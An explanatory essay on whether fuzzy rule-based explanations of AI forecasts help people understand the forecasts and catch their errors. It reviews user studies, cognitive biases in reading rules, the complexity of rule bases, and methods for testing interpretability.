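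In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of this second group, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. The explanation was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or photographs of four meals it classed as similar, and each of the 65 people saw each kind for half of the meals.

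| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Trust in the decision task, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

In the proxy task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, but when they made the decisions themselves, they trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Each decision had two possible answers, and when the AI recommended the wrong one, people accepted it 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals. A developer who relied on users' trust ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that led people to accept more errors.

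Buçinca and colleagues describe the ingredient lists as "deductive" explanations, but the lists were not if-then rules, so the result may not apply to fuzzy rules. They also don't separately report how often people without explanations caught the AI's errors. The study therefore shows that people caught fewer errors with one kind of explanation than with the other, but it doesn't show that they caught fewer than they would have with no explanation.

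Overall, people were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The explanations improved decisions, but people could have done about as well by always agreeing with the AI, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

Attention may explain why the two tasks gave different results. People have to study the explanation in a proxy task because the question is about the AI, but when making a decision they can accept the recommendation without studying it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists demanding and followed the AI to avoid checking them. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking through their reasoning made them pay more attention to the explanations.

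Asking analysts to work through a fuzzy rule base and predict its score is also a proxy task. It tests whether they can follow the rules, but analysts who pass may not follow them when they have 50 warnings to review before noon.

Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when the explanations hid its bias than when they revealed it. A surrogate could have the same effect by accident if its rules left out an input that the forecaster was misusing.

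### Catching the errors of a fuzzy tree

*A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations from a fuzzy decision tree helped people spot its mistakes. The tree classified beers into eight styles, such as stout or lager, by colour, bitterness and strength. The 26 participants were all computer scientists with a master's degree or a doctorate, recruited through mailing lists for researchers in fuzzy systems.

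Each participant judged four of the tree's answers, two right and two wrong, as correct, incorrect or doubtful. They saw the tree with the active branches highlighted, how closely the beer matched each condition, and a description of what was usual for each style. Half of them also saw an ordinary explanation, for example that a beer is a stout because it is brown or black. The other half saw an enriched version that pointed out which of the beer's features were usual or unusual for that style.

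The table combines both groups, with the published percentages converted into numbers of people.

| Tree's answer | Accepted | Doubtful | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, with low confidence | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 16 | 6 | 4 |

Participants accepted 32 of the 52 wrong answers (62%) and firmly rejected only seven. They were slightly less likely to accept a right answer that the tree gave with low confidence (58%). Except in the easiest case, they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

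Fernández and colleagues conclude that the enriched explanations helped people detect errors. People who saw them rejected five of 26 wrong answers, compared with two of 26 for the other group. But the groups differed by only three judgements, and the researchers report no significance test. The enriched group also took longer. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study cannot show whether having an explanation was better than having none.

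An accurate explanation of a wrong answer can sound as reasonable as an explanation of a right one. If the tree classifies a dark lager as a stout because the beer is dark, the explanation is accurate but the classification is wrong. To catch the mistake, a reader needs to know something the tree doesn't use, or notice that the beer is unusual for a stout in some other way.

The participants knew how fuzzy systems work but may have known little about beer. A diplomat or physician using fuzzy rules would probably know their own field well but little about fuzzy systems. The study also had no separate black box, because the tree made the forecasts itself. It therefore does not show whether practising experts make better decisions with fuzzy rules beside a black-box forecast than with the forecast alone. The egg, insulin and meal experiments do not show this either, because they tested lay people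 and did not use fuzzy rules.

### Doctors and cancer risk scores

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) summarises several studies that tested other kinds of explanation with practising doctors. In one, general practitioners in the United Kingdom saw a computer's estimate of a patient's cancer risk. In 26% of cases, the estimate changed how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist, but it reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines, so these doctors might have benefited from relying on the estimate more.

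In a follow-up study, adding a chart of the factors behind the score did not make doctors trust or use the score more. Another study found that feature attribution did not help intensive care doctors make prescribing decisions. But in a different study, interactive explanations increased healthcare professionals' trust and accuracy.

Rago and colleagues then tested several explanations of the cancer score on members of the public and medical students. People found a simple written explanation clearer and more trustworthy than a chart based on SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. This advantage disappeared when the simple explanation was also shown as a chart, which suggests that people were responding to the text more than to the method behind it.

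Even the simple text is easy to misread. In one example, a patient has a 31.9% risk of cancer, and the explanation lists how much each factor increased it: 30.8% for difficulty swallowing, 28.7% for age, 22.1% for indigestion, and so on. The increases add up to more than 100%. Each figure shows how far the risk would fall if only that factor changed, so readers should not add the figures together, though they may be tempted to when they see percentages in a list.

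*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies from the previous five years. Explanations generally raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but had mixed effects on trust and on tests of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

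### How readers misjudge rules

Experts who do read the rules may find some of them more convincing than the evidence warrants. Developers often assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this by showing people a short and a long rule that applied to a similar number of cases and asking which was more plausible. They collected 2,958 judgements from 390 online workers in five related experiments, using rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, films and the quality of life in cities.

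Fürnkranz and colleagues found no evidence that participants preferred shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four subject areas. They deliberately chose areas in which participants could understand the rules but not reliably check them, so experts might judge rules in their own field differently.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes 20 psychological effects that could distort how people read rules, including the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, 85% of people who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The word "feminist" makes the description sound more like Linda, and extra conditions may make a rule more convincing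 in the same way. They can also make the rule more accurate, but they usually leave fewer past cases to support it.

People also tend to give too little weight to the number of cases behind a percentage. Kliegr and colleagues compare two rules that predict whether a film will get good ratings. One is right for 80% of the films it covers and the other for 90%, but the first has ten times as much support. If the first covers 100 films and the second covers ten, the statistical uncertainty is very different:

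| Rule | Films predicted correctly | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language film from 2006 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Film from 2006 by a particular director | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |

The second rule looks better, but it could easily do worse than the first on new films. Experts who read rules about wars will often face this problem because wars are rare.

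Another common mistake is to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. Tettey's neural network gave a warning for 77% of the disputes in the test data, but only 4.2% of its warnings were followed by a dispute. An analyst who remembered 77% as the chance that a warning was right would greatly overestimate the risk of a dispute.

Familiarity can also make a rule seem more plausible. People may prefer a condition they recognise, such as a well-known alliance, or a rule they have seen many times. For example, an engineer who saw the same rule eight times in Khaled and colleagues' desalination model might count it as eight pieces of evidence when it is only one.

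People can misread even the word "and". In one experiment on the Linda problem, about a quarter of participants took "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to include anyone who was either. Someone who reads the condition "the rain is heavy and the soil is wet" this way will expect the rule to apply on more days than it does.

Most of this evidence comes from general psychology. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the same effects occur when people read rules that a computer has learned.

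### Ways to help experts notice errors

Kliegr and colleagues suggest a remedy for each bias, often training or a clearer display. Training in logic makes the conjunction fallacy less common but does not eliminate it. In one study, offering people money for correct answers reduced the rate of the fallacy from 58% to 33%, so some of the errors may come from a lack of effort.

Practice with a forecaster's actual mistakes may help its users more than general training. But the insulin experiment shows that a little practice is not enough. After 18 cases with feedback, participants estimated the system's accuracy at 75% on average, when it was actually 67%. Experts would probably need many more examples, chosen to show the conditions in which the forecaster fails.

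Clearer displays of uncertainty could help with small samples. Kliegr and colleagues recommend writing "80 out of 100 films" instead of "80%", because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. They also recommend showing a confidence interval. A fuzzy system could display similar counts beside each rule, with the rule's firing strength in the current case.

Information about uncertainty can also make people doubt correct forecasts. In the beer study, participants could see how strongly each branch of the tree applied. They accepted 25 of the 26 right answers that the tree gave with high confidence, but only 15 of the 26 it gave with low confidence. They accepted 16 wrong answers at each confidence level. The sample was small, and because the beers differed, confidence may not have caused the drop in accepted right answers.

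A third approach is to ask experts for their own judgement before they see the forecast. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which this worked better than any of the other ways of presenting the system's advice. People who have already committed to an answer have to notice when the system disagrees, which gives them a reason to examine the explanation. Some older medical and expert systems used a related method, which *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* calls critiquing. The program analyses a plan and compares its risks with those of the alternatives, so the user has to think about the reasons for the plan.

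Asking experts for their own judgement first takes time, and they may then cling to it. The general practitioners' reluctance to change their referral decisions, even when the score could have helped, suggests this risk is real. A foreign ministry could reserve the method for its most serious warnings. If it recorded each analyst's first judgement, final decision and the outcome, it could count how often the forecast and rules led analysts to correct a wrong judgement, and how often they led analysts to abandon a right one.

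## When does a fuzzy rule base stop being interpretable?

Readers can misjudge even a clear rule, and many fuzzy rules are not clear. Hüllermeier calls the interpretability of learned fuzzy systems a "myth" and argues that researchers assume rules are easier to understand than formulas, although they have no good objective way to measure this. On this view, fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models, and often less so.

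The criticism is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because Hüllermeier accepts that experts can understand small models they wrote themselves. The article is an argument with no test on readers, but it describes specific ways in which a rule base can become unreadable, and later systems provide examples.

### Too many rules

A rule with a condition on every input covers only one combination of labels, so a complete rule base needs a rule for every combination. With three labels for each of the seven inputs in the conflict data, that would mean 3⁷ = 2,187 rules, and each additional input would triple the number. An analyst who spent a minute on each of the 2,187 rules would need more than 36 hours to read them once.

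Hüllermeier traces the problem to the flat structure of rule bases. Suppose trade has the same effect on the risk of a dispute whatever the distance between the capitals. A person would state that once, but a complete rule base repeats it for every distance label. Decision trees have a similar problem, since accurate ones often have hundreds of nodes.

Developers can shorten the rules. Ajimoto, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments*, allow at most two conditions per rule. With n inputs and m labels for each, the number of rules is:

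m² × n(n − 1)/2 + m × n + 1

The first term counts the rules with two conditions, the second counts those with one, and the last counts the single rule with no conditions. Seven inputs with three labels each give 189 + 21 + 1 = 211 rules.

Shorter rules apply to more cases, though. Neighbouring labels overlap, so a value can partly fit two of them. A single case can therefore fire four rules for each of the 21 pairs of inputs, two for each single input, and the rule with no conditions, or 99 in total. In the complete rule base, a case can fire 2⁷ = 128 rules. Limiting rule length cuts the number of rules by 90%, but the number that can fire for a single forecast by only 23%.

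### Several rules at once

When several rules fire, the reader needs to know how the system combines them. Ajimoto and colleagues give each rule a weight, which is positive if the rule supports Class 1 and negative if it supports Class 2. The software multiplies each rule's firing strength by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses Class 1 if the total is zero or more.

Their example has two inputs, each with the labels "small" and "large". The table shows their case, with inputs of 0.2 and 0.4, beside a second case with inputs of 0.4 and 0.5.

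| Conditions | Weight | Contribution, first case | Contribution, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 0.8 | 0.384 | 0.24 |
| Small and large | −0.2 | −0.064 | −0.06 |
| Large and small | −0.4 | −0.048 | −0.08 |
| Large and large | −0.7 | −0.056 | −0.14 |
| Total | | 0.216 | −0.04 |

In the second case, the top rule makes by far the largest contribution and supports Class 1, but the other three rules together outweigh it, so the answer is Class 2. An expert who saw only the top rule would have a reason for the wrong class.

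Ajimoto and colleagues recommend reading the rules with the largest weights when there are too many to check. In a test on iris flowers, the rule with the largest weight linked the versicolor species to petals of medium length and width. That rule usefully summarizes what the classifier learned, but it may not explain the classifier's answer for a particular flower.

### Three fuzzy rules that become six

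A system can avoid the adding up by letting the rule that fires most strongly decide alone. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, show how much complexity can remain. They translate fuzzy rules into crisp ones that always give the same answer, and count the results. Their example has three rules for two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

- If x₁ is low, then the class is 0.
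- If x₂ is high, then the class is 1.
- If x₁ is high, then the class is 2.

For x₁, membership in "low" falls from 1 at 1.12 to 0 at 4.96, where membership in "high" starts to rise. For x₂, membership in "high" rises from 0 at 1.19 to 1 at 3.88.

The three rules look complete, but a reader cannot tell from them what happens when x₁ is low and x₂ is high. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, the degrees are 0.51 for "low" and 0.30 for "high", so the class is 0. If x₂ rises to 3, its degree becomes 0.67 and the class changes to 1. A full description takes six crisp rules:

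| x₁ | x₂ | Further condition | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.96 | Up to 1.19 | None | 0 |
| Below 4.96 | Above 1.19 | "x₁ is low" holds more strongly than "x₂ is high" | 0 |
| Below 4.96 | Above 1.19 | "x₂ is high" holds more strongly than "x₁ is low" | 1 |
| Above 4.96 | Above 1.19 | "x₂ is high" holds more strongly than "x₁ is high" | 1 |
| Above 4.96 | Above 1.19 | "x₁ is high" holds more strongly than "x₂ is high" | 2 |
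| Above 4.96 | Up to 1.19 | None | 2 |

When Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues put this table into plain words, they mistakenly assign the last region to class 1, although their own crisp rule gives class 2. These specialists made the mistake while explaining a set of three rules, so a busy expert could certainly misread one too.

A set of N fuzzy rules can produce up to N × 2^(N − 1) crisp rules, because any group of rules might fire together in some region and any rule in the group might win there. The limit is 12 for three rules and 5,120 for ten. On a dataset about vehicles, ten fuzzy rules turned into 1,024 crisp ones and the classifier was right 55% of the time, while an ordinary decision tree with 94 rules was right 68% of the time.

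The number of fuzzy rules is a poor guide to complexity. One classifier with five fuzzy rules was equivalent to 16 crisp rules, and another with five was equivalent to 63. A third, trained on the same data as the second, had seven fuzzy rules but was equivalent to only 45 crisp rules.

Counting crisp rules has limits too. Four of the six crisp rules in the example still compare degrees of membership, so the reader needs the curves to apply them. The three fuzzy rules do give a good overview of where each class is most likely, but they are least helpful in borderline cases, where an expert probably most needs an explanation.

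### Labels that lose their meaning

An expert who reads "the rain is heavy" will assume that the curve behind "heavy" matches the ordinary meaning of the word. Hüllermeier gives two reasons to doubt this when a program has fitted the curve. The program chooses the curve that gives the most accurate forecasts, whether or not it matches that meaning. The curve also depends on which cases are in the data, so a few extreme values can move it.

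Evenly spaced labels can also shift in this way. Khaled and colleagues use a formula that centres "low" on the smallest value in the data, "high" on the largest, and "medium" halfway between them. If a flood agency applied it to daily rainfall between 0 and 100 mm, "medium" would be centred on 50 mm and "high" on 100 mm. Adding one storm of 200 mm to the records would move "medium" to 100 mm. A day with 100 mm of rain would then change from completely "high" to completely "medium", even though the rules had not changed. Khaled and colleagues let experts adjust the starting positions, and for skewed data an expert should probably set them without reference to the extremes.

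Labels can also become relative without the reader noticing. If a program places "high democracy" at the top of the range in its data, the label means that a pair of states scores high compared with the other pairs in the sample, but a diplomat may take it to mean that both governments hold free elections.

Hüllermeier also questions where the fuzziness in a learned model comes from. When hydrologists draw a gradual curve for "heavy", it represents the vagueness of the word. A gradual curve fitted to rainfall records does not, because the records are precise numbers. Hüllermeier calls fuzziness learned from data "at best suspicious". The fitted curve may still improve the forecasts, but as a smoothing device rather than a description of what anyone means by "heavy".

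### Conclusions in formulas

Clear conditions do not help much if the reader cannot understand a rule's conclusion. Khaled and colleagues' desalination model has 15 rules with plain conditions on the pressure difference, the flow velocity and the molecular weight of the dissolved substance that draws water through the membrane. But each rule ends in a formula for the rate at which water passes through.

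Tuning the fitted formulas reduced the average error from 32% to 7% and left the rules' conditions unchanged. But the coefficient for molecular weight changed sign in eight of the 15 rules. In the rule for medium weight, medium pressure and low velocity, it went from 0.36 to −0.73. An engineer who had learned from the first version that a heavier substance speeds up the flow in those conditions would have learned the opposite from the second.

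Such reversals are possible because the data constrain the blend of the formulas more than each formula by itself. Suppose two flood rules each fire at 0.5, and the score should be 0.5. Conclusions of 0.9 and 0.1 give the right average, but so do 5.5 and −4.5. Because of this effect, the coefficients became extremely large when Khaled and colleagues fitted the formulas without penalizing large coefficients. The penalty keeps them moderate, but it does not give each formula a meaning of its own.

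The conflict model had the same weakness. An analyst could read its two rules in a minute but had to calculate the score to find out whether they predicted war or peace.

### Inputs without names

A condition such as "rain is heavy" refers to something an expert can measure independently. Some newer systems, like Fuzzy-MoE, instead apply their rules to unnamed numbers inside a neural network.

In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) try to give such numbers a visible meaning. Their images come from a camera capsule that the patient swallows. A neural network divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The program groups similar patches, chooses a typical example of each group as a prototype, and labels a new patch's similarity to each prototype as low, medium or high. A typical rule classifies a patch as abnormal if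 its similarity to one abnormal prototype is high and its similarity to one normal prototype is low.

The rule base is compact, with 35 rules of at most six conditions each. Its AUC for separating normal from abnormal images was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for two conventional classifiers that used the same numbers. The rules reproduce the system's decisions exactly.

The software displays each prototype as a real patch of tissue, but a doctor cannot see why the network rates two patches as similar. The reason might be an inflamed surface or the lighting. The prototypes' labels are also uncertain, because the program marks every patch in an abnormal image as abnormal, including healthy tissue and background. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes. One advantage of displaying the prototypes is that a doctor might notice one that shows healthy tissue.

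Rule length also doesn't show how much a doctor would have to learn. Using 15 prototypes per class instead of five raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 and kept the rules equally short, but it tripled the number of patches a doctor would have to become familiar with. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave a test with clinicians to future work.

### KANFIS and FISformer

Some researchers build fuzzy rules into deep networks and call the result interpretable. In *KANFIS*, Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026) present a neuro-fuzzy model that avoids an explosion in the number of rules by adding the degrees to which conditions are met instead of multiplying them. As evidence that people can interpret it, they print the six most important rules for a power plant and six for patients' health records, and match each rule to a textbook or research paper. They reduced the number of rules for this purpose and did not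 ask engineers or doctors to read the results.

The printed rules join their conditions with "&", which a reader will take to mean that all of them must hold. In one power-plant rule, the conditions are that exhaust vacuum is low, air pressure is medium and humidity is high. The formula behind it is:

0.3070 × (2.96 × vacuum degree + 0.14 × pressure degree + 0.16 × humidity degree)

If the vacuum is completely low and the other two conditions do not hold at all, the rule still contributes 2.96/3.26, or 91%, of its maximum. It would contribute nothing if the conditions were combined by minimum or multiplication. The rule depends mainly on the vacuum, but its wording gives all three conditions equal prominence.

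Some of the explanations also do not match the rules. One rule for the health records has the condition "age is high" and a negative weight on the score for high risk, but Yong and colleagues explain it by saying that old age increases cardiovascular risk. The rule could still raise the predicted risk if it lowered the scores for low and medium risk even further, but they print only one of the three scores. They explain another rule as a case of high blood pressure, although its condition is medium blood pressure.

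The power-plant rules have a similar problem. Yong and colleagues say that almost every rule follows a set of principles, one of which is that output is higher when humidity is higher. But the printed rules that mention humidity add as much as 0.20 to the score when humidity is low and only 0.05 when it is high. Someone who knows the accepted theory and looks for a source to support each rule can easily miss a rule that contradicts the theory.

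KANFIS can also have several layers. Conditions in the second layer would refer to the outputs of the first, which have no names, so the printed rules would lose even their partial meaning.

A transformer normally uses a calculation called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. *FISformer* (Haznedar and Karacan, 2026) replaces attention with Takagi–Sugeno fuzzy rules. The resulting model had the lowest average error on six of seven groups of forecasting data.

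Haznedar and Karacan describe the model as transparent and interpretable, but they do not print any learned rules or test the model on readers. They compare forecasting errors, learning rates and shapes of membership function, and analyse the computing cost. The rules would be hard to print because there are so many. The model turns each series of measurements into 256 or 512 internal numbers and applies three rules to each number. With 256 numbers per series, a dataset with seven series needs 7 × 256 × 3 = 5,376 rules per layer, and a traffic dataset with 862 sensors needs 662,016. The model has two to four layers.

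The published equations also combine two internal numbers from the same series, although Haznedar and Karacan describe the rules as measuring relationships between series. The series influence one another only when the model rescales the results so they add up to 1. FISformer may forecast well, but there is no evidence that anyone can interpret it.

### What keeps a rule base readable

Most of these failures come from how developers build and present rules, so developers can avoid many of them. The simplest protection is a small model with familiar inputs and conclusions stated in words. The flood system at the start had two inputs and two rules, and an officer could work out its score by hand.

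Developers can also check whether the labels are distinct. For bell-shaped curves with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, Khaled and colleagues use this measure:

- S = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)
- similarity = 1 / (1 + S)

Similarity is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for very different ones. Khaled and colleagues report an average of 0.115 for the labels they fixed in advance and 2.610 for those a clustering program produced. The recommended limit is 0.45. The fixed labels caused no obvious loss of accuracy.

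The figure of 2.610 must be a mistake or come from another calculation, because the printed formula cannot give more than 1. For the four distinct pressure curves in the clustered model, the formula gives an average of about 0.58. That is still above the limit, so the conclusion that the clustered labels overlap too much seems right.

The measure also depends on the units. Two rainfall curves with the same spread, centred on 40 mm and 80 mm, have a similarity of 0.02. In metres, the same two curves have a similarity of 0.96. Khaled and colleagues put their inputs on a standard scale, so they can compare their two models, but a limit of 0.45 means little without such a scale.

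Another measure they describe avoids this problem by taking the highest degree to which any one value fits both labels. For neighbouring labels in their fixed design, this is about 0.14, so the labels are very distinct, but a value halfway between "low" and "medium" fits either word only to that degree. Developers who separate their labels too far will leave some values that no word describes.

For models with many inputs, Hüllermeier discusses hierarchical designs, in which the output of one small rule base becomes an input to another. A function of three inputs, f(x, y, z), might become g(x, h(y, z)), where h combines y and z into a single result. A rule base that combines two inputs with three labels each needs nine rules. Seven inputs need six such rule bases, or 54 rules in total, compared with 2,187 in a single rule base.

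However, the intermediate results need names. A conflict model might combine distance and a shared border into "ease of reaching each other", which an analyst could judge independently. If a program picks the combinations, it may produce a quantity that nobody recognises. Hüllermeier warns that hierarchical fuzzy systems are hard to design and may be even less interpretable than flat ones. The same article suggests fuzzy pattern trees, which combine inputs step by step using simple operations such as "and", "or" or an average instead of a set of rules at each step.

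### Testing whether people can interpret the rules

In *Neuro-fuzzy systems in internet of medical things*, Chilipa and Nyirenda (2026) reviewed 55 articles about neuro-fuzzy systems for connected medical devices. They say that rule structures "require explicit evaluation for interpretability, stability, and clinical usability". They identify practical clinical interpretability as a recurring gap in this research, most of which used past data, simulations or prototypes.

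Developers can begin by counting the rules and their conditions. Khaled and colleagues cite recommended maximums of three, seven, and seven plus or minus two conditions per rule, the last based on how much people can hold in mind. The two original conflict rules had seven conditions each and would pass the looser limits, yet Tettey found them too complex to interpret. Developers should therefore also report how many rules fire in a typical case, how many labels the reader has to learn, and whether the conclusions are words or formulas.

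Stability requires a separate test, for which a developer can draw many random samples from the data, fit the model to each one, and record how far each label's range shifts, how often each rule reappears and whether any coefficient changes sign. The label "heavy rain" has a settled meaning if it starts between 38 and 42 mm in nearly every sample, but an expert should not rely on it if it starts anywhere between 20 and 70 mm.

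Rules can also become outdated as conditions change. Ajimoto and colleagues trained their classifier on artificial data in which the classes gradually moved. It was about 97.5% accurate, but at some stages the rule with the largest weight for a class still described where that class had been earlier. Accuracy alone would not have shown an expert that this rule was out of date. The researchers suggest gradually shrinking the weights so that what the classifier learned earlier has less influence.

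To find out whether people understand the rules, researchers need to ask them to predict the system's output for new cases. In some of these cases, several rules should fire with similar strength, because people can often guess the output in easy ones. Experts may also predict correctly from their knowledge of the field, so the test should include cases where the system's output differs from what they would expect. To test Hüllermeier's claim that fuzzy rules are no easier to understand, researchers also need a second group to do the same task with another kind of model, such as a short list of weights.

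Domain experts can then judge whether the rules make sense. The reviewers should not be the developers, and they should write down the effect they expect from each input before they see the rules. Researchers could also mix in some false rules with reversed conclusions. If experts accept "age is high, so the risk is low" as readily as the true version, their approval of the other rules is very weak evidence that those rules make sense.
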